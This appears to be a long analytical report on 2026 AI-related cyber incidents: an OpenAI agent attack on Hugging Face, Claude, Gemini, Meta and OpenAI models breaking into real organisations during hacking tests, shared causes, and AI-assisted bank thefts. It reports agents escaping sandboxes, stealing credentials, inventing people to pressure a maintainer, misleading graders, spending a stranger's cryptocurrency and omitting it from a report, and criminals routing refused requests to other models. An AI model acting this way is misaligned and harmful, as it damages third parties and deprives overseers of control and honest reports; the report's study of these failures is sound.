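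Forlini quotes David Sacks, formerly the Trump administration's adviser on AI, as saying that there is no reason to limit American models on tasks that Chinese models handle without trouble. But the filters are meant to hinder attackers, and a provider that dropped them would help attackers as well as responders. One difficult investigation is also weak evidence of how many attacks the filters prevent. Hugging Face itself said that the episode was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models", although its business depends on open models and Delangue has spoken against restricting them.

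### Remedies for responders

One remedy is **verified access**, in which a provider checks in advance that a customer is a genuine security team and then relaxes the filters for that customer's account. In the example above, if the check cuts the share of attackers from one in 100 to one in 10,000, the provider should now help. According to Calcalist, the difference between attack and defense often lies in who gives a command, which system they control and what authority they have. The check supplies this information, which the provider can't get from the text of a request.

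However, an approved account would be worth stealing. OpenAI's agents first got into Hugging Face using leaked logins, and a thief with a verified responder's login would get both a model with weaker filters and the responder's good reputation. Providers could limit the damage by tying access to particular machines and monitoring how customers use it. Small organisations that have never applied for approval would still face refusals in an emergency. Lee, whose post-mortem recommends testing a cyber-capable open-weight model in advance, argues that a tested model, unlike an exception process, is a fallback.

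Verified access also leaves a confidentiality problem, because the victim would have to send another company logs that referred to stolen credentials. In July that company might even have been OpenAI, before anybody knew that its agents were responsible.

The second remedy is to keep **a vetted local model** ready, as Hugging Face advises. No outside provider can then refuse the request, and the evidence stays in-house. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* adds that a team should try its tools on real malicious material before it needs them. This advice takes little effort to follow and is probably the most useful in the debate, because one such trial would have revealed the refusals before an attack.

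Local models also have drawbacks. Someone has to pay for the machines and keep the model up to date. In the comments under Hugging Face's statement, one reader asked whether organisations with little computing power could run a local model at all, and another replied that four small AI computers would be enough. No provider can monitor how local models are used, which also helps attackers who use open-weight models.

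Sherman accepts that a Chinese model could contain a backdoor, a hidden flaw that somebody might exploit later. But he points out that a ban on such models would have left Hugging Face with only the American ones that had refused. A responder can reduce the danger by running the model on a machine with no internet access and giving it no power to change anything, though that would not help if the model misread the evidence without anyone noticing.

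Even an honest model could misread an attacker's logs if they contain text designed to mislead it. OpenAI found that its agents had printed text of this kind to mislead automated graders. Lee warns that the Hugging Face logs were full of agents' monologues as well as the code that looked like rootkits. He prefers rebuilding from clean copies to trusting a reconstruction of what the attacker did. Rebuilding is expensive, but it does not depend on any model reading the logs correctly.

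### What the companies have changed

Much of OpenAI's incident response plan is about stopping its own agents sooner. The company is extending automated monitoring of agents' reasoning to training and tests, and aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying behaviour. It expects on-call staff to pause the work unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. It is also building a way to end a test automatically when nobody responds, and says it will decide who may halt a test and who tells the affected parties.

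This might have made a difference on July 19. At 13:03, an hour after the first alert, the agents had not yet begun reading the 956 secrets. But the comparison is rough, because that alert came from a network security tool and the 30-minute targets apply to monitoring agents' reasoning.

Staff let the run continue after the June 27 alert. Under the rule, they would also first have to show that the alarm was false. But they may face too many alarms. If OpenAI runs 20,000 agents and one in 1,000 sets off a false alarm, staff will have 20 to clear, and they may then clear a true one as well. OpenAI plans to add tripwires, which should help. Lee recommends something similar to other companies: fake credentials and servers that nobody has a legitimate reason to touch.

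None of this would have stopped a filter from blocking Hugging Face's requests. In its plan, OpenAI urges wider use of AI in defence but makes no provision for outside responders when a hosted model blocks their requests. Hugging Face said in July that it was sharing its experience with the providers concerned.

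## Similar incidents at several AI developers in 2026 and their shared causes

On July 23, 2026, two days after OpenAI said that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, Anthropic began searching its own records for similar incidents and found suspicious test runs the same day. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organisations during tests of the models' hacking ability.

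All three break-ins began in environments built by Irregular, an Israeli start-up that tests models for leading developers. Anthropic had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but Irregular's machines had a live connection. In one exercise, the made-up target company had the same name as a real website. Claude Opus 4.7 had trouble reaching the made-up company, attacked the real one and got into a database with several hundred rows of production data.

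In another exercise, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public registry for Python software. Fifteen real systems ran it within about an hour. One belonged to a security company, and Claude used credentials stolen from it to get further into the company's systems. A third model, which Anthropic used only for research, scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one before it concluded that the target was real and stopped. In September, Infosecurity Magazine reported a fourth case that Anthropic's first search had missed.

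Other customers of Irregular had similar incidents. OpenAI (2026) described a model that exploited a real website with the same name as a fictional target. Mann reports in *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing* that Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 broke into a company and changed its internal systems. Google confirmed in The Irish Times' *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (2026) that Gemini guessed a password to get into one company and used logins it found in public repositories to get into two others.

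The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body, had deliberately left the internet connection on so that agents could download tools. Its *Incident Report* counts 19 unauthorised actions in 10 of 122 test runs. In the worst case, an agent running on Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to press the maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused.

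In a lawsuit filed on November 16, California's attorney general alleges that an OpenAI agent escaped its sandbox during a training run in September and used an outside chatbot. OpenAI noticed within minutes, but the run continued for two hours, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*. No court has tested these claims.

In October OpenAI disclosed seven incidents of misalignment, covered in The Hacker News' *OpenAI Research Model Spent 3rd-Party Test ETH Without Permission* (2026). Kovacs's *OpenAI Models Hacked Data Portals, Raided a Crypto Wallet to Finish Tasks* (2026) reports that models forged access tokens and copied non-public records when they were supposed to look up public data. Another model had no funds for a coding task, so it spent test cryptocurrency from a stranger's wallet and left this out of its report.

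*How Cos. Using AI Agents Can Avoid Protected Data Incidents* (Carlson, 2026) lists Australia's Medicare statistics service among the systems that agents entered. The agent that entered it was probably OpenAI's, because California's attorney general cites Australian government websites in his case against the company.

| Models | Date of event (2026) | Date made public (2026) | How it came to light | Source |
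|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: early version of Opus 4.6 | January | September 9 | Anthropic checked records it had missed | Infosecurity Magazine |
| Anthropic: Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and a research model | From April | July 30 | Anthropic searched its records after OpenAI's announcement | Anthropic |
| Google: Gemini | May | September 18 | Irregular told Google in late July; the press reported it later | The Irish Times |
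| OpenAI: unnamed model in Irregular's test | Unclear | August 4 | Irregular told OpenAI on July 29 | OpenAI |
| Meta: Muse Spark 1.1 | Unclear | August 5 | The press reported it and Meta confirmed it | Willison |
| Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in AISI's test | July 25–28 | By August 4 | AISI's security monitoring raised an alert | AISI |
| OpenAI: unnamed research model | September 20 | Late September | OpenAI detected it during training | IBTimes UK |
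| OpenAI: data portals and test cryptocurrency | Unclear | By October 16 | OpenAI disclosed it | Kovacs |
| Probably OpenAI: Medicare statistics service | Unclear | By November 3 | Unclear | Carlson |

### How far one disclosure explains the others

Four of these disclosures came between July 30 and August 5, but the events behind them went back at least to April. Part of what had changed by that summer was that people were looking for such incidents, though the news could easily have given the impression that models had suddenly become more dangerous. Anthropic reached two of its three victims in July, and neither had noticed a break-in. Irregular says it told all the affected developers in late July, as ETV Bharat reported in *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026).

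The number of incidents that the public hears about depends on three things:

reports = incidents × P(someone notices) × P(whoever notices goes public)

After Anthropic's announcement, the law firm Lowenstein Sandler cautioned that two disclosures in nine days did not establish an industry pattern. Later disclosures do establish that the problem was widespread, but they are poor evidence that it was growing, because reports also rise when developers get better at noticing incidents. For example, if there are 20 incidents a year and developers publish everything they find, raising the chance of noticing an incident from 10% to 60% raises reports from 2 to 12 with no change in the models' behavior.

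OpenAI's July announcement, however, explains only why so many old incidents surfaced together, not why they happened. Some incidents also came to light without a search. AISI discovered its incident when its security team responded to data leaving through Tor, a network that disguises where traffic comes from, and OpenAI caught its September agent during the run.

Anthropic later widened its search from about 141,000 transcripts to 481 million. A first scan picked out 9.2 million for Claude to review, and Claude found the same four incidents and no others as severe. This suggests that Anthropic had already found most of its serious cases, if Claude reads such records reliably. One reason for doubt is that a separate set of monitors, which read a model's reasoning, missed the Mythos 5 incident when Anthropic tested them, because that reasoning led them to conclude that nothing was real.

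Public counts are probably still too low. Google said it did not announce Gemini's break-ins because the model had done no damage. Casar (2026), a member of the US Congress, complained that Anthropic had not told him how often its internally deployed models had acted outside their authorised containers in the past year. California alleges that OpenAI publicly reported 27 cases of lost control but told investigators of more than 80. Ranking developers by the number of incidents they have admitted would therefore penalise those that search hardest and publish most.

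### One evaluator and several developers

Irregular argues in *Addressing Recent Incidents* that its customers' disclosures all refer to one underlying issue in one test scenario and are "not materially separate incidents". In the scenario, a malicious employee wants data from his company's production database. Irregular's engineers had checked whether the company name they invented was in use, but they missed a little-known website. Models attacked outside targets in fewer than one in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps, which made the problem hard to spot.

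Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, rejected this argument in The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem*. "A shared root cause is not the same thing as a single incident," he said. Anthropic's account supports him, since its first three incidents each involved a different scenario. The duplicate name explains the attack by Opus 4.7, OpenAI's case and one of Gemini's, but is unrelated to the package on PyPI. All of these cases involved an open internet connection.

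The incidents were a fairly clear common-cause failure. A mistake at one supplier, Irregular, exposed at least four competing developers, and a single repair protected them all. Irregular no longer lets any model go online during a test, according to an unnamed source in Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026). Each developer could also have checked the connection itself, and Anthropic admits it should have.

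Only five of the nine rows in the table involve Irregular. The Irish Times also links Irregular to the Hugging Face attack, but OpenAI says that case was separate. ComplexDiscovery points out that Irregular was not involved in that attack or in another incident, which occurred while a firm called Frontier Security was testing the Chinese model Kimi.

In the remaining cases, AISI and Irregular's customers had switched off the filters that normally block hacking, as OpenAI's own testers had. That left containment as the main barrier, and it failed or was deliberately loose. Anthropic found that the filters on one of its released models would have blocked the company's first three incidents.

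Many of the models were also stuck. Opus 4.7 and Anthropic's research model could not reach their simulated targets, and the early Opus 4.6 could not abort its task. The model that raided the wallet had no money. Some of AISI's prompts wrongly led agents to believe they could not solve the challenge within the rules. The Hugging Face attack also began with tasks that agents thought impossible. But AISI warns that fixing the tasks would not be enough, because some agents misbehaved even when they had the instructions they needed.

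### Whether training was a shared cause

OpenAI found that its training had rewarded agents for getting around restrictions. If other developers train models in similar ways, their models might learn similar behavior, and closing Irregular's connection would not fix that cause.

Anthropic at first thought its incidents were closer to an operational failure than to misalignment, because Claude kept writing that it was in a simulation. It changed its mind in September, after its researchers replayed parts of the Mythos 5 transcript with edited evidence. When the edits made it clearer that the internet was real, the model acknowledged possible harm more often but attacked about as often as before. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Fresh copies of Mythos 5 shown single pieces of the evidence without the rest of the transcript were much more likely to recognise a real system.

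Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 was reckless and had interpreted evidence in whatever way allowed it to continue. On this reading, the open connection gave the model an opportunity that its own tendencies made it likely to take. The incidents would not have happened in a sealed environment, as Anthropic says, but the model would have had the same tendencies the next time it had an open connection.

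The origin of those tendencies is less certain. Anthropic found examples of this biased reasoning in records of its reinforcement learning, but the rate did not rise as training went on, so the company doubts that training rewarded the habit directly. It found no single root cause, though adding more training environments designed to teach good behaviour reduced the biased reasoning. OpenAI and Anthropic both use reinforcement learning and both produced models that persisted past clear limits, but nobody has shown that the same training practice was responsible at both companies.

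### The beta-factor model

Engineers who assess nuclear plants estimate how often a pump and its backups will fail together. One simple method for this, the beta-factor model, also works for AI developers.

Let *p* be the chance that a given developer has a serious failure in a year. Let *β* (beta) be the share of that risk that comes from a cause common to all developers. Each developer's risk then has two parts:

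- its own part, (1 − *β*) × *p*
- the shared part, *β* × *p*

All *n* developers fail if the shared cause strikes, or if each of them fails for its own reasons. When the risks are small, this is approximately

P(all fail) ≈ *βp* + [(1 − *β*)*p*]ⁿ

In a hypothetical example, three developers each have a 10% chance of a serious failure in a given year. If the failures are independent, *β* is zero and the probability that all three fail that year is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001, or 0.1%.

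Now suppose a fifth of each developer's risk comes from a shared cause, so *β* is 0.2. The shared part is 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02. Each developer's own part is 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08, and 0.08³ is about 0.0005. The total is about 0.0205, or 2%, and nearly all of it comes from the shared part. This is 20 times the first figure.

Each developer is exactly as safe as before. The chance that at least one of them fails falls slightly, from about 27% to 24%, because more of the failures happen together. So an official who looked only at each company's record, or at the number of years with a failure, might not notice the shared cause until it led to several failures at once.

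Adding more developers hardly lowers the chance that all of them fail in the same year. For ten developers, that chance would be one in ten billion if their failures were independent, but it stays at 2% if *β* is 0.2. The result depends heavily on *β*. With three developers, the chance is about 0.6% if *β* is 0.05 and 5% if *β* is 0.5.

Nobody knows the real value of *β* for AI developers. The table isn't enough to estimate it, because Irregular's share of the cases partly reflects how thoroughly people searched its tests. The model also assumes that a shared cause affects every developer or none, but Irregular's mistake affected only its customers, and in most runs their AI models stayed inside the simulation.

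The formula also omits the effect that one developer's failure can have on another's risk. During AISI's tests, GPT-5.6 Sol reused a GitHub access token that an agent from another developer had left in public, a small cascade between competitors' models. A failure can also lower another developer's risk. OpenAI's announcement in July led Anthropic to stop all its cyber tests within two days, which presumably prevented some failures.

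Finally, the formula counts failures in the same year but doesn't account for their size or timing. Three failures in one week would strain responders far more than three spread over the year.

### Whether different models make the same mistakes

A shared cause could also lie in the models themselves. In *Position* (2026), Goemans, Altman and colleagues discuss the danger of a "monoculture", in which a subtle flaw in one or a few dominant models turns up everywhere. Models from competing companies could pose a similar problem if they are enough alike.

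Kim, Garg, Peng and colleagues measured this similarity across more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). On one set of test questions, when two models both answered wrongly, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Two models guessing at random among the three wrong answers to a four-choice question would agree a third of the time. Models from the same company tended to be more alike, but the larger and more accurate models made similar errors even when their developers and designs differed. Buying from two leading developers may therefore give less protection than it seems to.

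Giving wrong answers to test questions is quite different from attacking strangers' computers. AISI's runs offer a more direct comparison because seven models faced the same two simulated networks, and only two of them took unauthorised action. Mythos 5 did so in 9 of its 43 runs (about 21%) and GPT-5.6 Sol in 1 of 35 (about 3%), while the other five models did so in none of their 44 runs. Differences in ability may explain part of this gap, since a weaker model may not get far enough to do anything alarming.

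Anthropic found similar variation among its own models. In a simulated replay of the PyPI case, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1.

In Irregular's tests, the models differed more in what they did after gaining access than in how they gained it. Irregular says the website with the duplicate name was so poorly secured that most leading models could easily exploit it. Opus 4.7 continued after recognising that the company was real, while Google says Gemini stopped. Anthropic's research model also stopped, but it usually continued when researchers reran it from earlier points in the transcript. A single run in which a model stops is therefore weak evidence that the model is safe, and the only public evidence that Gemini stopped is Google's own statement.

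### Competitive pressure and the pauses

Clare argued in 2024 that competition raises risk at every stage of AI development. If he is right, competitive pressure is the broadest shared cause, because it would explain both the hurried tests and the dangerous habits.

Irregular's account gives this some support. A round of testing usually involves thousands of simulations on several models, with results due in 48 to 72 hours. That leaves little time to check where every machine can connect or to read what every agent did. But Irregular does not blame the deadlines for its mistake, and Anthropic's models had unintended internet access in both January and April. A single rushed job can't explain both incidents, though constant haste might if nobody ever had time to go back and check.

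AISI's case suggests that competitive pressure is not a complete explanation. The institute sells no products and has no commercial rivals, but its agents still attacked real people's projects. It says it had judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models and did not reassess the risk quickly enough as the models improved. Competition may still have contributed indirectly, because a fast-moving industry can cause this kind of mistake even in an organisation that isn't competing in it.

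If competition left developers no choice, they would not stop work voluntarily, but in 2026 they did so several times:

- Anthropic halted all its cyber tests on July 23, and OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), an AI-generated summary, also mentions a temporary halt in training.
- OpenAI paused some of its model development for two weeks in the summer. The Associated Press reported in September that it had paused training of its latest models as well.
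- OpenAI also decided not to release its next Astra model because the agent did not stay within the scope of its tasks, according to a headline on the page of ITPro's *Six things OpenAI learned about AI from the Hugging Face incident*.

These decisions delayed the companies, and withholding a finished model probably cost OpenAI revenue. They show that a leading developer can slow down while its rivals carry on. But the halts came after models had misbehaved, when the companies also faced lawsuits and angry politicians, including Senator Bernie Sanders, who had demanded that they pause development. A company that stops after a public failure may still cut its testing short to meet its next launch date.

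The pauses with known lengths were also short. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a collective slowdown, and Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk backed him. This suggests they thought a company that paused alone for long would lose too much ground to its competitors, although a collective slowdown would also suit companies that are already ahead. President Trump had made the same argument about countries the week before, when he rejected limits on AI and said he was more concerned about losing America's lead over China.

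According to Inc. Russia, OpenAI responded to California's lawsuit by saying that such risks arise at all large developers and that the suit singles out one company for an industry-wide problem. The table supports the first claim. But even when the cause is shared, each company still has a duty to check its own sandboxes, and OpenAI had known since May that its agents were getting onto the internet.

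## How cyber capabilities spread, and whether defenders can keep up with repairs

Developers test hacking ability because a model that can take over a simulated network might help a criminal take over a real one. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete one of AISI's simulated attacks on a company network. Its successor, Mythos 5, attacked real targets in later tests. Anthropic did not release Mythos Preview to the public. By October, criminals were using other models to steal bank customers' data, and software maintainers had roughly twice as many newly discovered flaws to deal with as a year before.

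### A head start of a few months

The simulation, called The Last Ones, is a company network that an attacker has to take over in 32 steps. AISI estimates this would take a human expert about 20 hours. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, Mythos Preview finished all 32 steps in three of ten attempts and averaged 22 steps per attempt. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

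The test network was easier to attack than many real ones. Nobody was defending it, it had little security software, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once given access, and that the tests could not show how it would perform against a well-defended one. Help Net Security's *Testing reveals Claude Mythos’s offensive capabilities and limits* reported this as a finding that the model can't reliably attack hardened networks, which goes further than the evidence.

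*Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) quotes AISI as saying in May that a newer version had finished The Last Ones in six of ten attempts, up from three, and a second simulation, Cooling Tower, in three of ten. With so few attempts, the improvement on The Last Ones may be luck, but no model had completed Cooling Tower before. In November 2025, AISI estimated that models' cyber capabilities were doubling every eight months, and in February 2026 it shortened the estimate to 4.7 months. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* reports that Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 substantially exceeded even the faster trend, though it is unclear whether this was a one-off jump.

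Anthropic planned to give the model to defenders first, so that they could repair their systems before attackers had anything similar. InvestorPlace's *The Biggest AI Story You Missed* (2026), an investors' newsletter, reports that the US Treasury secretary and the chair of the Federal Reserve encouraged large banks to run the model against their own networks. Such a head start lasts until somebody releases a comparable model without restrictions.

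AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates that recent open-weight models performed about as well on cyber tasks as the best closed models released four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025 the gap was six to ten months. GLM-5.2, which Hugging Face used to investigate the July attack, matched Opus 4.6, released four months earlier, on a set of 70 short tasks. On The Last Ones it got only as far as Opus 4.5, released nearly seven months earlier.

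The estimate is based on only two open-weight models, and AISI considers the network results weaker evidence because it has few such simulations. AISI did not tune the open models for the tests, so they may be slightly more capable than the results suggest. More importantly, the comparison covers closed models' progress only up to February 2026. If the same gap applied to Mythos Preview, an open-weight equivalent would have appeared between early August and early November, but AISI says it can't predict from its figures whether open models will repeat Mythos Preview's jump in capability.

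A later test suggests that they had not done so by the summer. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* describes a joint British and American evaluation of Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Kimi K3 did better than GLM-5.2 but was far behind the leading American models, and its safeguards did not block misuse.

Uren (2026) argued in June, in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, that restricting Mythos no longer made much difference. This seems premature for the most demanding attacks, but it may be closer to the truth for ordinary crime, since many criminals do not need the best model and would like a cheap one. A full run at The Last Ones cost about $85 with Opus 4.6 and an estimated $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, although the DeepSeek model did not get as far.

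### What AI contributed to the thefts of 2026

The best-documented case began before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Between late December 2025 and mid-February 2026, one person broke into nine Mexican government agencies. Researchers later recovered the attacker's records. Check Point Research's *AI Threat Landscape Digest March April 2026* (2026) reports that 1,088 prompts led AI to run 5,317 commands, about five per prompt. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, helped with the break-ins. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 analysed the stolen data, and the attacker used its output to set new tasks for Claude. A person still directed the work, but AI did labour that might otherwise have needed a team.

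Other investigators have found similar operations in Latin America. Trend Micro, a security company, identified two campaigns against governments and financial organisations there. It thinks separate groups ran them, though their tactics were strikingly alike. Unit 42, the research group of Palo Alto Networks, also describes two clusters of attacks that relied on AI, one against Brazil's financial sector. Those clusters shared some infrastructure, so they may be less independent than they look.

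In October Straiker, a security start-up, described a more automated operation. According to Infobae's *Investigan a un grupo vinculado con México que usó Claude y Grok* (2026), Straiker says that a group called CyberCartel aimed at more than 400 financial targets in Latin America, and that a database linked to it held 4,493 records, including passwords and access keys. SBS News' *AI 에이전트, 중남미 금융사 400곳 자동 해킹* reports that xAI's Grok gathered information about the targets, four agents built on Claude looked for the best way to attack, and another Claude model coordinated them. If Claude refused a request, the system passed it to Kimi. If Kimi also refused, the system used malicious code that needed no further help from a model.

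This arrangement makes each company's safeguards less useful. Suppose two models each independently refuse a harmful request 80% of the time. Both refuse only 64% of the time, so an attacker who can try both gets help in 36% of cases instead of 20%. If both refuse, the attacker can still fall back on the prepared code.

The figure of 400 is the number of banks targeted, according to Business Today's *AI agents powered by Claude, Grok, Kimi allegedly target 400 banks*, which adds that nobody has independently verified the findings across all of them. The headline of Tom's Hardware's *CyberCartel hacking gang used Claude and Grok AI agents to automate attacks* says the group stole data from all 400. Straiker gave no total for successful break-ins or stolen money, according to DonanımHaber's *Hackerlar yapay zekayı kullanarak yüzlerce bankayı hedef aldı*. CyberCartel has existed since at least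 2012, so AI probably made an established gang faster, but it is hard to say by how much without a count of its earlier attacks.

The South Korean thefts came to light on September 30. Park (2026), in *AI-powered attacks on banks expose technological lag in Korea's financial cyber defenses*, counts seven financial firms and more than 67,000 people affected. About 25,000 of them were Shinhan Bank customers, whose stolen details included names, phone numbers and incomes. The banks' statements in Korea JoongAng Daily's *AI hackers target Korea's banks, trigger industrywide security review* indicate that the intruders did not reach transaction data. They entered through less important systems, such as a service for loan brokers and a sales support system.

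At first the evidence that AI was involved was indirect. Investigators found traces of ARTEX, a free tool that connects to AI models and directs agents to look for weaknesses and plan attacks. Lim Jong-in, a security professor quoted in The Korea Times' *How AI emerged as new threat in Korea's bank hacking crisis* (2026), thought it highly likely that AI was used because people could hardly have attacked so many firms in a few days. Speed alone is weak evidence, since simple scripts are fast too. As of October 6, the authorities had not established that AI carried out the attacks, according to Mint's *South Korea bank hacks*. In November the FBI linked the thefts to ARTEX in a notice covered by Infosecurity Magazine's *FBI Highlights Growing Abuse of AI-Driven Pentesting Framework ARTEX*.

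Capabilities also spread when attackers adopt tools published for security testing, as happened with ARTEX. Its developer released it in July for authorised testing, and attackers were using it by August. Some gained privileged access less than three hours after choosing a target. ARTEX doesn't include a model, and the FBI found that attackers mostly connected it to DeepSeek's cheaper models, which showed no obvious safeguards when users presented their requests as security testing. The developer withdrew ARTEX on October 8, but copies remained. NDTV Profit's *AI-Powered Hacking Threat* says researchers could see more than 1,600 installations exposed on the internet in early November.

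Keeping Mythos Preview from the public could delay the spread of that model's abilities, but it did not affect free tools that make weaker models more useful to criminals. Those tools were apparently enough to get into systems that banks had neglected.

ARTEX also figured in an attack on ConnectWise's customers, though accounts of the damage differ. Infosecurity Magazine says that a break-in affecting users of ConnectWise's cloud backup service gave attackers access to more than 2,250 downstream organisations. NDTV Profit describes attempted sign-ins at these organisations, not confirmed access. iAfrica's *FBI Warns AI Hacking Tool ARTEX Is Powering Fast, Automated Cyberattacks Worldwide* also describes attempts, but adds that Huntress, a security company, identified at least 162 organisations that the attackers compromised.

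In Korea, the thefts may also have shaken confidence in the banks. Park (2026), in *Banks race to ramp up AI defenses as deposits fall after cyberattacks*, reports that demand deposits at the five largest lenders fell from 675.5 trillion won to 655.4 trillion in 11 days, a drop of about 3%. If customers moved their money out of fear, this would be a case of misuse leading to a systemic effect. But people also withdraw money for ordinary reasons, and the cause of the drop cannot be determined from the totals.

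### Whether the data support the name "Black October"

Some security practitioners began to call the month "Black October" after several security problems were announced within a few days. Sundararajan's *Black October* lists weak cryptographic keys at eMudhra, an Indian company that issues digital certificates for websites; two critical flaws in the programming language PHP; a break-in at the AI software project LiteLLM; and a flaw of the highest severity in GitLab, a platform for software developers. The Center for AI Safety's *AI-Driven Cybersecurity Issues Heighten Fears of “Hackpocalypse”* adds Microsoft's largest software update ever, which fixed more than 1,400 flaws.

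The PHP flaws caused the most alarm. PHP runs about 70% of the websites whose server language outsiders can identify. People had suspected since 2004 that this kind of attack was possible, but nobody could make one work until two groups of defenders used AI. Details leaked before a repair was ready, and on the same day OpenAI announced that it had found critical flaws in PHP. Volunteers did much of the repair work, and the first official fix did not cover older versions. Cloudflare, which protects websites, said attempted attacks rose from thousands to millions.

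The trouble here started with defenders' own research, and the leak gave attackers a chance to use it. The Straits Times' *AI-discovered bugs may soon trigger fresh disruptions, cyber experts say*, a Reuters report, found tentative evidence in the PHP case that more disclosed flaws need not mean more successful attacks. It also reports that some operators, including governments, took their sites offline because they did not think they could repair them in time, so those sites had outages without a break-in.

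Disclosures were already rising before October. ITPro's *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing, but AI is changing the types of flaw* reports that Google counted 10,740 in August, more than double the monthly figure at the start of the year. In June, FIRST, an international association of response teams, expected about 66,000 in the whole year, according to Help Net Security's *AI vulnerability discovery is pushing 2026 CVEs toward 66,000* (2026). That forecast may already look low. Google says attackers exploited about 18 flaws a month from January to August, or one in 431 of those disclosed, which implies some 62,000 disclosures in eight months if both figures refer to the same set of flaws.

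Some of the increase in recorded flaws came from two organisations that catalogue them expanding their work and adding old entries. But the counts miss some discoveries, because when AI finds flaws in cloud companies' own systems, the companies often repair them without publishing anything.

The number of flaws that need urgent attention matters most for defenders. That number has grown, because the total has grown while the dangerous share has held steady, although Help Net Security says the steady share has kept the burden flat. By Google's count, exploited flaws rose by about 70%, from an average of 10.5 a month in 2025 to 18. Attacks on zero-days, which are flaws with no repair yet, rose less, from eight a month to 11.

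These figures are better evidence that 2026 was a bad year than that October was a uniquely bad month. Google's series ends in August and counts discoveries and attacks but not repair times, so it can't show whether defenders were falling behind. Some of the events behind the name were also older than they seemed. The Daily Dot's *Is AI Making Cyberattacks Harder To Stop?* mentions attackers who had tampered with a company's update servers between April and July. As with the AI developers' disclosures in the summer, the announcements were closer together than the events.

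### Why a small increase in work can overwhelm a team

Suppose a security team can repair 100 flaws a week and takes them in the order they arrive. New flaws arrive at random, at an average of *λ* (lambda) a week, and some take longer to repair than others. In the simplest model of such a queue, the average time between a flaw's arrival and its repair, in weeks, is

delay = 1 / (100 − *λ*)

The formula only works while *λ* is below 100. Multiplying the delay by *λ* gives the average number of flaws open at any time.

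| New flaws a week | Average delay | Average number of open flaws |
|---|---|---|
| 80 | 0.05 weeks | 4 |
| 95 | 0.2 weeks | 19 |
| 99 | 1 week | 99 |
| 120 | Keeps growing | Grows by 20 a week |

Going from 80 to 95 flaws a week increases the work by less than a fifth but quadruples the average delay. At 80, the team has enough quiet hours to catch up after a busy day, but at 99 it has almost none, so each busy day leaves a backlog that lasts for weeks.

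This is why a second incident can do more damage than the first. A team that can repair 100 flaws a week and normally gets 80 can still cope if an emergency adds 15 a week for four weeks. The average delay will rise towards 0.2 weeks, though it would take more than a month to reach that level. If another emergency of the same size begins at the same time, 110 flaws arrive each week, ten more than the team can repair, and after four weeks it has about 40 extra open flaws. Once both emergencies end, the team can repair only 20 more flaws than arrive each week, so it needs about two more weeks to catch up.

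The two emergencies brought equal amounts of work, but the second gave attackers many more unrepaired flaws to try and delayed repairs to flaws from the first. Unrelated failures can make each other worse in this way whenever the same people have to respond to them.

In practice, staff time does seem to limit repairs. Help Net Security reports that AI can find more flaws than analysts can check and repair, and that dips in the published counts are often due only to staff being ill or on holiday. October's announcements put different products at risk, but an organisation that used both PHP and GitLab would have had to deal with them in the same week. It isn't known how many organisations fell behind because of the overlap.

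A sensible team would repair urgent flaws first, though, rather than work strictly in order of arrival. Suppose 120 flaws arrive each week, and the team can recognise the five urgent ones and interrupts other repairs to fix them. The urgent flaws then wait about 0.01 weeks, or less than two hours for a team that works around the clock, while the backlog of other flaws keeps growing. Because attackers exploit so few flaws, good sorting could prevent most of the harm from overload.

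But sorting takes time, usually from the same people who do the repairs, and it requires them to guess what attackers will do. A flaw that looked unimportant may become urgent a day later if somebody publishes a way to exploit it.

### Whether AI helps defenders more

In the queue model, AI can speed up repairs as well as add to the work. If it raises the team's capacity from 100 repairs a week to 150, the team can handle the 120 new flaws a week that would otherwise have overwhelmed it. The average delay is then 0.03 weeks, which is shorter than before the surge.

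There is some evidence for this optimistic view. Mozilla used Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6 to find 271 flaws in its Firefox browser, and repaired them all for a single release. Anthropic's Claude models apparently helped discover many of the flaws that Microsoft repaired in October, according to the Center for AI Safety. OpenAI's programme for repairing open-source software led the team that wrote the PHP fixes. Sundararajan also describes how Anthropic applied formal verification, which proves mathematically that software meets a specification, to more than 100 open-source libraries. It found flaws that trillions of test runs had not detected.

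Defenders have some lasting advantages too. Developers can search a program for flaws before they release it, and so before attackers can. Once they fix a flaw and users install the new version, attackers can no longer use that flaw against those users. Daniel Stenberg, who leads development of curl, a widely used file-transfer tool, told Reuters that AI tends to find exotic flaws that are hard for criminals to exploit.

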